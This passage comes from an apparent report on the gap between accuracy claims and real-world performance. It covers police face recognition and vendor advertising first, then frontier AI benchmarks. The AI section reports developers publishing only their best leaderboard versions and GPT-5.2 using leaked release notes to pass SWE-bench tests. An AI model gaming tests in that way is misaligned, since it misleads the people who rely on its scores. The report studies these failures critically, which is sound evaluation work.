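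A police force could estimate that share by recording every search, following each lead to its outcome, and checking a sample of identifications against evidence that doesn't depend on the face. The ACLU of Florida believes the Pinellas sheriff does not internally audit FACES's accuracy or how partner agencies use it.

We also can't tell from these cases how much the software's racial bias contributed. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are black. This could be because police used an algorithm with more false positives for black people, because they searched for black suspects more often, or because their galleries held more photographs of black people. To separate these causes, we would need the missing records of who was searched for and which algorithm police used. Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams are white, so bias against black people can't explain every case.

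### 2,878 arrests in New York

Police defend the technology by pointing to the people it has helped them find. The New York Police Department made 2,878 arrests from face searches in its first five years of using them, or about eleven a week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation also reports that police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and that in 2023 the FBI and an American child protection centre used it to identify or arrest 68 people suspected of trafficking.

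These are substantial benefits, and critics who list only the wrongful arrests leave them out. But the NYPD's figure has the same gap as the ACLU's. It counts the 2,878 arrests that followed a search, without showing how many were of the right person. That total would be the same whether the police arrested about 29 innocent people (1%) or about three (0.1%). Even if somebody reviewed every arrest and found no mistakes, ISO/IEC's rule of thumb would support only a claim that the error rate was below about 0.1%.

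The total doesn't show how many of those arrests depended on the software either. Detectives might have found some of the same people from a fingerprint or a tip, perhaps more slowly. Police also arrested the wrong people because witnesses were mistaken long before they had face recognition. To find out whether searches cause more wrongful arrests than they prevent, researchers would have to compare similar crimes that police investigated with and without face recognition, and the seventeen cases and the 2,878 arrests don't provide that comparison.

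### Detroit, Indiana and Kentucky

When Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it barred its officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Its police have made 91% fewer face recognition searches since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*, an AI-generated summary of news reports. That period begins before the settlement, so part of the drop may have other causes, such as publicity about Woodruff's arrest.

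Three of the fifteen arrests on the ACLU's list were in Detroit, all between July 2019 and February 2023. The absence of later Detroit arrests is encouraging, but three is a small number and cases can take years to emerge. The fall in searches also doesn't show how many useful leads the police have given up.

Indiana's law, which took effect in 2026, applies at an earlier stage. If police used face recognition to identify a suspect, they "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the person committed the crime. Under Detroit's rule, as Yu and Wessler describe it, a witness can still pick a lookalike before police have any other evidence against him, and officers who already believe they have the right man then look for more. Dillon's lawyers say O'Connell requested the lineup with Dillon based only on the search. If so, a rule like Indiana's should have stopped him.

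Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. They list nine in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. The ACLU's figures imply about eight, and the difference appears to be Alonzo Sawyer, whose match an officer confirmed by eye, according to Dillon's complaint. A rule about lineups would not have helped Parks or Kimberlee Williams, because officers also confirmed their matches by comparing the pictures themselves. The effect of Indiana's law will depend on how much "other evidence" its courts require.

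Osorio sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who had arrested him for cheque fraud without holding a lineup. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Florence's police, like Jacksonville Beach's, had a policy that treated matches only as leads.

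The ruling lets the lawsuit continue. It doesn't find Kilmer liable, and he denies wrongdoing. Meredith refused him qualified immunity for now. That immunity shields American officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Other federal courts don't have to follow the decision.

A corroboration requirement might not have helped Woodruff, because a witness had picked her from a lineup and the police could have counted that as corroboration. ACLU (2024) argued in her case that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called Woodruff's arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Levy found that the officer had been unaware of the flawed face recognition, according to SAN's *Judge dismisses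 claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*. An officer who seeks a warrant may know little about the search behind it when different people handle each step.

Jason Killinger is suing in Reno, Nevada, over his arrest in 2023. The police department's liability may depend on how it trained its officers, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026). At least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police from using face recognition, and a legislative committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit its use in arrest warrants.

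Rules that require corroboration work only if officers and judges know that a face recognition search was done. The bank's investigator did not mention the search to police in two of the three Maryland counties that sought Kimberlee Williams. Yu and Wessler accuse the police of concealing it from the court that issued the warrants.

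## How do test results become sales claims, and who checks them?

Few police forces test face recognition themselves, so buyers get much of their information about a product's accuracy from its supplier, which often cites the product's place in NIST's rankings. NIST publishes full tables of error rates, but suppliers and the trade press choose which figures to repeat and can leave out the conditions attached to them.

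In early 2023, the best miss rate in NIST's searches of 12 million mugshots was 0.12%, at a threshold that allowed false positives in three of every 1,000 non-mated searches. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that IDEMIA had "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces". That is almost certainly the same result, but the sentence omits the threshold and presents the number of people in the gallery as the number NIST searched for. NIST's 2019 study used a gallery of that size with only about 154,500 mated searches.

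### Four winners of one test

IDEMIA led only one of the categories in that update, and three other companies could also truthfully advertise a first place in NIST's test. CloudWalk came first with side-view mugshots, visa and border photographs, kiosk photographs, and border photographs taken at least 10 years apart. SenseTime led on a second mugshot gallery and on webcam pictures, and NEC led on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart.

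With so many categories, most good suppliers will lead at least one. If ten suppliers were equally good and chance decided which of them led each of 24 rankings, a given supplier would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.9^24) of leading at least one. The true figure would be lower because real rankings are not independent: an algorithm that does well with one kind of photograph tends to do well with others.

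A supplier that does not come first can still claim a high rank by comparing itself with fewer competitors. Innovatrics, a Slovak company, placed tenth in a border control category in November 2024. That put it in the top three among suppliers of large government identification systems, according to Biometric Update's *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard*. Trueface called itself the third-highest Western firm with kiosk photographs in 2021, and Biometric Update's *Trueface among Western facial recognition accuracy leaders* found that it ranked 15th of 133 in NIST's table.

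A claim of "over 99% accurate" does little to set an algorithm apart from its rivals. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that 233 of 503 algorithms exceeded 99% accuracy when comparing a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph. None reached 99% when comparing an unposed photograph with one from a kiosk.

### What ROC and IDEMIA announced

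In September 2025 the American supplier ROC announced "record-setting" results in NIST's tests. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most of the scenarios NIST had tested for identification. Their main claims rest on these conditions:

| Claim | Type of test | Threshold | Gallery | Miss rate in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC: first among Western vendors with border-lane and kiosk photographs | Identification, right person ranked first | None | 1.6 million | Not given |
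| ROC: first among Western vendors, third worldwide, with visa and border photographs | Verification | FMR of one in a million | Does not apply | Not given |
| ROC: second among Western vendors with side views | Identification | Not stated | Not stated | Not given |
| IDEMIA: first with all types of mugshot | Identification | Not stated | Up to 12 million | Not given |
| IDEMIA: first with visa and border photographs | Identification | Not stated | Not stated | Not given |

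IDEMIA's claims probably rest on the limit NIST has used in its recent identification tables, three false positives per 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, but a reader who doesn't know those tables has no way to tell.

In its charts, ROC compares itself only with other Western vendors, a grouping that NIST's leaderboard does not use. This excludes strong Chinese competitors such as CloudWalk. The comparison may suit an American agency that will not buy Chinese software, but a rank within any group does not show how often the product fails.

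NIST's tables support the broad claim that ROC is a strong supplier. Biometric Update reported that in March 2026 a newer ROC algorithm had the fourth-lowest rate of wrongly rejected mugshot pairs and the fifth-lowest for border photographs. Its worst ranking was 14th, in a category with heads turned at least 45 degrees. These results don't contradict ROC's third place in September, because both the algorithm and its competitors had changed.

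ROC's speed claim is inaccurate as worded. The company says it searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds, the fastest "of any vendor". In the 2019 study, NIST timed a search of 12 million records by Dermalog-5, from a German developer, at 850 microseconds on a single processor core, about 1,700 times as fast. Even if ROC's figure includes turning the probe into a template, that step took less than a second for the algorithms in the study, so Dermalog-5 would still have finished sooner. Dermalog-5 was much less accurate than another Dermalog algorithm, and ROC may well be the fastest among the most accurate vendors, but that is a narrower claim.

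ROC (2025) had gone further in March 2025, when it announced that it ranked number one in accuracy for law enforcement, border security and travel, "outperforming global competitors". The company had first places in several categories to support this. But when it averaged its errors over all the benchmarks, it came second among Western providers in both verification and identification, according to Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post ‘best in the West’ accuracy*.

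A sales claim can be complete in one sentence. In 2021 IDEMIA announced 99.5% correct identification at an FPIR of 0.1% in a search of 1.6 million visa and border images, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia's facial recognition accuracy confirmed as solution maintains top ranking*. The claim includes both error rates, the size of the gallery and the kind of photograph. IDEMIA's announcement of its 2026 algorithm, which is presumably better, contains less information.

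The 2026 announcement also calls mugshots and visa and border photographs the two "most operationally significant" scenarios, and it does not mention kiosks. The choice of category can matter far more than an algorithm's rank within it. The Federation of American Scientists looked at the algorithm that was best at comparing mugshots in March 2026. It missed about one true match in 500 on mugshots, but about one in 30 when kiosk photographs were compared against visa photographs.

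### "Top tier in fairness"

IDEMIA also claims to be in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives, but does not define the tier. The year before, its chief technology officer, Vincent Bouatou, went further and said that biases in its identification algorithm were "no longer measurable", according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots*.

NIST measures error rates for eight groups defined by sex and region of birth. One of its two summary measures divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If seven groups have a false positive rate of 0.1% and the eighth has 1%, the result is about 7.5. Doubling every rate would leave the result unchanged, so a good score means the groups have similar error rates, which could all be high.

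The gallery behind NIST's figures holds nearly nine times as many people from the largest group as from the smallest, so the figures are useful for comparing algorithms but don't apply to other galleries. NIST's guide points out gaps ranging from about 200-fold, between East Asian and Eastern European women, to threefold or less. IDEMIA's gap may well be among the smaller ones, but a police force with a different gallery would have to measure it again.

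A supplier can also lose first place quickly. Three days before IDEMIA's announcement, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between suppliers were narrowing. Five weeks later, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, "storms the 1:N leaderboard". When the leaders' error rates are nearly equal, a change of rank may make no practical difference to a customer.

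### The version on the customer's computers

NIST tests prototypes, which may differ from the products customers run. NEC submitted one algorithm in June 2018 and another in October. One had ten times as many misses as the other but prepared templates much faster, so a customer with millions of photographs to process might reasonably have chosen it. Cognitec said in 2019 that its actual products balance accuracy against speed, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*.

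A newer version of an algorithm can be less accurate than the one before it. Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches in June 2018 and in 0.52% that October. NIST's leaderboard initially shows only the most accurate algorithm from each developer. A customer who runs a different version has to look for it in the tables that list every entry, and may not find it there.

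Installed software normally stays the same until somebody pays for an upgrade. In 2019, NIST advised buyers to check whether their software was older than the prototypes in the study and to ask suppliers for the latest version. It noted that searches that had once failed might now succeed, so police could reopen unsolved cases.

British police were still running Cognitec's version 5.5 in 2025, so NIST's figures for the company's 2024 entry did not apply to their searches. The Home Office learned how the installed version performed on different groups by having the National Physical Laboratory test it.

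### Clearview and the 834 politicians

Clearview AI, whose software searches photographs collected from the internet, used a test of its own. In October 2019 a three-member panel, including a former chief judge of New York, searched Clearview's gallery of 2.8 billion images for 834 members of Congress and of the Texas and California legislatures. In its report, the panel rated the software "100% accurate" for every demographic group and said it had followed the ACLU's method from the Rekognition test. Clearview used the rating to promote its product to police.

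The ACLU objected that the two tests were different. It had searched for politicians among mugshots of other people, so every match was false, whereas Clearview had searched a gallery that already contained the politicians' pictures. The ACLU was testing how often the software would return the wrong person when the right one was missing, which Clearview's 834 searches could not show. In ISO/IEC terms, Clearview had measured FNIR and published nothing about FPIR.

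The photographs were also easy to match, because politicians' official portraits are clear and many other pictures of them are online. Police may have only one blurred still of a person who rarely appears online. Even for politicians, no misses in 834 searches would show only that the miss rate was probably below about 0.4%.

Clearview first entered NIST's tests in 2021 and did well, so its software was probably good, but the 2019 test was still poor evidence for the claim. Clearview now says it holds more than 70 billion images, about 25 times as many as in 2019, which gives each search many more chances of finding a lookalike.

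### Rite Aid and the software nobody tested

NIST does not police suppliers' advertising or approve their announcements before they appear, though its reports include a disclaimer that naming a product implies no endorsement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices after they occur, and it has brought two cases about the accuracy of face recognition.

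The first, in December 2023, was against a user of the technology, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It had run face recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested the software's accuracy before using it nor asked its suppliers whether they had. One supplier's contract expressly gave no warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid filled its watchlist with poor-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones, and did not track how often the alerts were wrong.

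The FTC found thousands of false positives. In one five-day period, a single watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles. Anyone who looked at the alerts together could have seen that one person couldn't have visited all those shops, without knowing any error rates. False positives were also more common in shops in mainly black and Asian neighbourhoods.

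Rite Aid disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a pilot programme it had ended years earlier, but agreed to settle. Besides the five-year ban on face recognition for surveillance, the order requires the company to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid later uses any automated biometric surveillance, it must test the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, tell customers about it, investigate complaints, and shut the system down if it cannot control the risks. The order doesn't set a maximum error rate.

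### IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias"

In the second case, in December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision, a Californian supplier of face recognition for home security systems and other products, of making advertising claims it could not support. The company had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". It also said that it had trained its software on millions of faces and that a photograph or video could not fool the software.

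According to the complaint, the training pictures showed only about 100,000 people, and the company made altered copies of the pictures to increase their number. IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the top 100 in NIST's tests as of December 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim about photographs and videos.

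The FTC's order against IntelliVision, made final in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across demographic groups or its resistance to spoofing. The company must have competent and reliable testing before it makes such claims. It must also keep records of how and when it ran each test, the results, and the number and origin of the images and people involved.

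IntelliVision also settled, so no court examined the evidence in either case. The FTC relied partly on NIST's tables, which shows that public testing helps outsiders check suppliers' claims. But the order covers only unsupported claims, so it would probably not stop a supplier from advertising a genuine first place in a category it had picked for that purpose.

Gaps between demographic groups are still common. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that they persisted in verification even as the leading suppliers changed.

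### What to ask a supplier

A buyer should write down the error rates it can accept before reading any rankings. NIST suggests considering whether face recognition can meet a "formal written accuracy requirement" at all, given how much worse results are for poor photographs. If it can, NIST generally advises preferring the most accurate algorithm, as long as the ranking uses the same kind of images and mode of search as the buyer will.

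The supplier should state which version it will install and under what name NIST tested it, or confirm that NIST never did. For that version, the buyer needs the miss rate (FNIR) and false positive rate (FPIR) at the threshold it will use, measured with a gallery and photographs similar in size and quality to its own. A police force that plans to search without a threshold needs the miss rate for the number of candidates its staff will review in each search, and separate evidence of how often those staff pick the wrong person. Both kinds of buyer need error rates by demographic group, with the number of people used to calculate each rate.

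The buyer can get some of this from NIST's tables, but not results for its own cameras, gallery and staff. Those require a trial with people whose identity the buyer knows, some in the gallery and some not. Even a trial too small to confirm a rate like 99.9% can expose a serious fault. The buyer should repeat the trial after every upgrade and reset the threshold if the scale of scores has changed.

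The contract should state the promised error rates and the conditions under which they hold, and give the buyer a remedy if the trial doesn't confirm them. If a supplier advertises 99.88% accuracy but won't warrant any accuracy in writing, the buyer bears the risk, as Rite Aid did with one of its suppliers.

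## Which lessons apply to reports of what frontier models can do?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also announce them with near-perfect scores. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning.

The abilities behind these scores have grown very fast. In 2026 AI agents solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize. Faults in a benchmark are therefore no reason to doubt that the progress is real. But users still can't tell from a score how well the model will do different work under different conditions, and several lessons from face recognition can help them work that out.

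### The version that took the test

Face recognition suppliers sometimes submit one version of their software for NIST's tables and sell another. Meta did something similar in April 2025, when it promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a second-place rating on the public leaderboard LMArena. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rating, not the version Meta released for download. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

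LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, gets its ratings from visitors. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains, a visitor types a request, compares the answers of two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating *R* for each model. The chance that a visitor prefers model A to model B is roughly

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means that visitors prefer the leader about 64% of the time.

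Every such rating is partly luck, so a developer that tests several versions and publishes only the best score tends to get an inflated rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site allowed a small group of companies to do this, with Meta, Google and Amazon among the main beneficiaries. In the study's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The researchers also entered several versions on the real leaderboard and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

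If the versions really differ, part of the gain is real, because the developer has found the one visitors like best. Users benefit only if the developer releases that version. NIST limits this kind of selection by restricting how often a developer can enter. LMArena could remove much of the incentive by publishing the score of every version a developer tries.

The version tested can also differ from the version released for innocent reasons. In November 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made by 23 September on an early snapshot of the model. METR discloses this, and testing before release is valuable because the developer can still act on the results. But the results describe the snapshot, and only repeating the tests on the model that customers use would show whether they hold for it.

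### Right once or right every time

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. These choices affect the score much as the threshold does in face recognition.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all from Google, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and given several tries, all five solved every family at least once. The five averaged 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

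Simple arithmetic shows why the figures move so far apart. If a model gets each attempt right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it succeeds at least once in four attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^4 and all four times with probability *p*^4:

| Right on each attempt | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41.0% |
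| 97% | over 99.9% | 88.5% |

The lenient rule makes a mediocre model look almost as good as an excellent one. Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored between 98.5% and 100% under the lenient rule and between 18.6% and 92.4% under the strict one. Face recognition algorithms with similar hit rates also differed more once NIST applied a threshold.

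The right rule depends on how the answers are checked. A mathematician with software that verifies proofs can let a model try a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes, so a single success is enough. A company that lets a model update customer records overnight without anyone checking the results needs it to be right every time.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also depends on a chosen success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and anyone who needs it to succeed nine times out of ten has to give it shorter tasks.

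The trend in these horizons is more reliable than their exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data therefore support the claim of exponential growth in abilities much better than they support a claim that a particular model can do, say, exactly a day's work.

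### Tools, time and budget

Testers also have to decide what a model may use. The effort they put into drawing out its full ability, called elicitation, includes giving it tools, time and supporting software. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. They ran each agent once with web search and once without:

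| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra scored 98% at a cost of less than $3 per problem. But that score comes from one run on 50 problems, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%, and a difference of three problems between two columns could easily be chance. GLM did worse with web search than without it. It made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through the rest. Because linked problems can fail together, 50 of them provide less information than 50 independent ones would.

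Another physics benchmark, *PRL-Bench* (2026), disables search, averages five runs and uses a language model to award marks for intermediate steps. Chandra and colleagues marked only the final numbers. Both designs are reasonable, but if a model scores 60 on one and 90 on the other, the second set of problems is not necessarily easier.

A developer can report test conditions briefly. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Readers can tell from the times that the newer model didn't gain its lead by taking longer.

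The ARC-AGI-3 result may be harder to interpret. According to the software company MindStudio, Astra scored 99.9% using an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart ran without one. Including the adapter would be fair if customers also get it. But some of the gap in the chart would still come from the adapter, and only testing the older models with it would show how much.

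### Mistakes in the answer key

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the official solutions. After the physicists corrected the solutions, these answers were all found to be right. Three such errors would have lowered Astra's score from 98% to 92%.

FaceNet had the same problem on LFW, where some of its apparent mistakes were wrong labels. As a system improves, mistakes in the test account for a larger share of its remaining "errors". Checking those errors is worthwhile, but it can only find problems where the system and the answer key disagree. If a model makes the same mistake as the expert, its answer is marked correct and isn't checked again.

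Coding tests have had worse problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix without access to the tests used to grade it. OpenAI built the set in 2024, with three software engineers reviewing each problem, and model developers widely used it to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

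OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, the tests or the description had serious faults. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Others checked for changes that the report didn't describe.

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the problems it had picked out as most likely to be faulty, so that rate doesn't apply to all 500. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. A skilled programmer with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

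OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to release notes for a later version of the software, which helped it guess a name that the tests required but the problem did not mention. The best score on the test had risen by six percentage points, or 30 problems, in half a year. The test could no longer show whether that gain was real.

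Epoch AI, a research group that runs SWE-bench Verified itself, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 problems. It also significantly upgraded its supporting software in February 2026, so even Epoch's own scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

Answer keys for difficult exams also contain errors, because few people can check them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-level academic questions, cites a later analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. At that rate, a scientist who answered all of those questions correctly would score about 70%.

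*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes cleaning up easy benchmarks until a perfect score is possible, then finding the hardest one on which a model achieves it. This is slow work, but it is the only way to measure rare failures, because if 2% of a test's answer key is wrong, nobody can distinguish a model that fails once in a hundred questions from one that fails once in a thousand.

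### How the questions were chosen

Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models answered correctly when tested on them before its release, according to the University of Sydney (2026). When it was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, then OpenAI's most powerful model, scored 8%. Those scores were low largely because of this selection. The selection may also explain some of the later rise in scores, because a model that missed a question by bad luck during the selection gets another chance at it in the published test.

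Kelly and colleagues also selected for failure, keeping a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the mistake would look absurd to a person. The 85.8% therefore probably underestimates how reliably models answer easy questions in general. But it does show that models newer than those five still make mistakes of this kind.

Chandra and colleagues wanted the set to represent problems that physicists meet in their work, so they kept problems whether or not an agent could solve them. Astra's 98% is therefore a better guide to such work than a score on questions chosen to defeat models. The range of problems is still uneven, because the organisers invited experts they knew and some fields produce checkable calculations more readily than others.

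### Who holds the questions

NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers, but testers of most frontier models can't do the same because the developers don't hand over the model. They have to send their questions to the company's computers. Even when Chandra and colleagues cut their agents off from the internet, they had to allow calls to the model's provider. A contract can forbid the company from keeping the questions or training on them, but outsiders have no easy way to check that it complies.

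Fresh questions are one remedy for contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. *TheoPhysEval* uses problems whose answers were unpublished, but some contributors had used AI tools to solve them, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak. They have now published the problems, so later models may have trained on them. The plan for *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, is to keep adding problems from new research, each with a date. Testers can then limit a comparison to problems newer than the models' training data.

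Another remedy is to publish only a sample. Google released about 20% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* and runs a public leaderboard for the whole test. This protects the unreleased prompts but requires people to trust a company that also competes in the test. The result gives no sign of favouritism. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) says in its headline that no Google model came first. The selection may even have favoured OpenAI slightly, since the panel of five models included two each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI.

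### Who pays, and who edits

Outside evaluators depend on developers for more than keeping test questions safe. METR says AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. In September 2026, it published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Anthropic did not pay for the work. It gave METR ten business days of access and could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text. METR discloses all of this at the top of the page, which is more than most face recognition suppliers disclose when they quote a test.

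In a longer investigation, METR had better access but less freedom to publish its findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. That reason is legitimate, and METR lists which important evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to take the central estimate largely on trust.

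The estimate quickly became a headline number. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the study as "claiming AI might be accelerating AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a fuller account. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Any acceleration in that range would matter, but a factor of 1.1 would call for a very different response from a factor of 2.9.

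### From the exam to the working day

All the exams so far correspond to technology tests, which run software on stored material. In mathematics, exam results have carried over well to real work. Chandra and colleagues note that models that did well on hard problems with known answers went on to solve open ones. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof whether it comes from an exam or from research.

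METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to a scenario test, with people doing a staged task. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. This confirms that the newer model keeps its advantage when a person is in charge, at least on one task. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, because every participant had one of the two models.

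METR's trials with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects are the nearest thing to an operational test. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to save them time. The result surprised many people who knew how well models were doing on coding benchmarks, and critics of AI still quote it.

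It describes tools that are now well over a year old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

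Neither later result excludes zero, but METR (2026) thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, much as a list of wrongful arrests leaves out the leads that officers checked and dropped. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made their time on any one task hard to measure.

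Surveying people is easier than running a trial but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that in March 2025 it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, though the trial had measured a slowdown in the same period. Both results could be right, because value differs from speed and the two studies covered different people. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

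The gap between exams and work now seems largest in tasks where success is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. Its full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

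Physicists describe a similar gap. Chandra and colleagues point out that researchers reach a calculation with a definite answer late, after choosing a theory, asking a good question and turning it into a solvable problem. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard and tend to propose new problems full of uninteresting detail. The physicists acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that others' experiences may differ. These weaknesses would explain why agents that solve nearly every problem in their set had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in the field.

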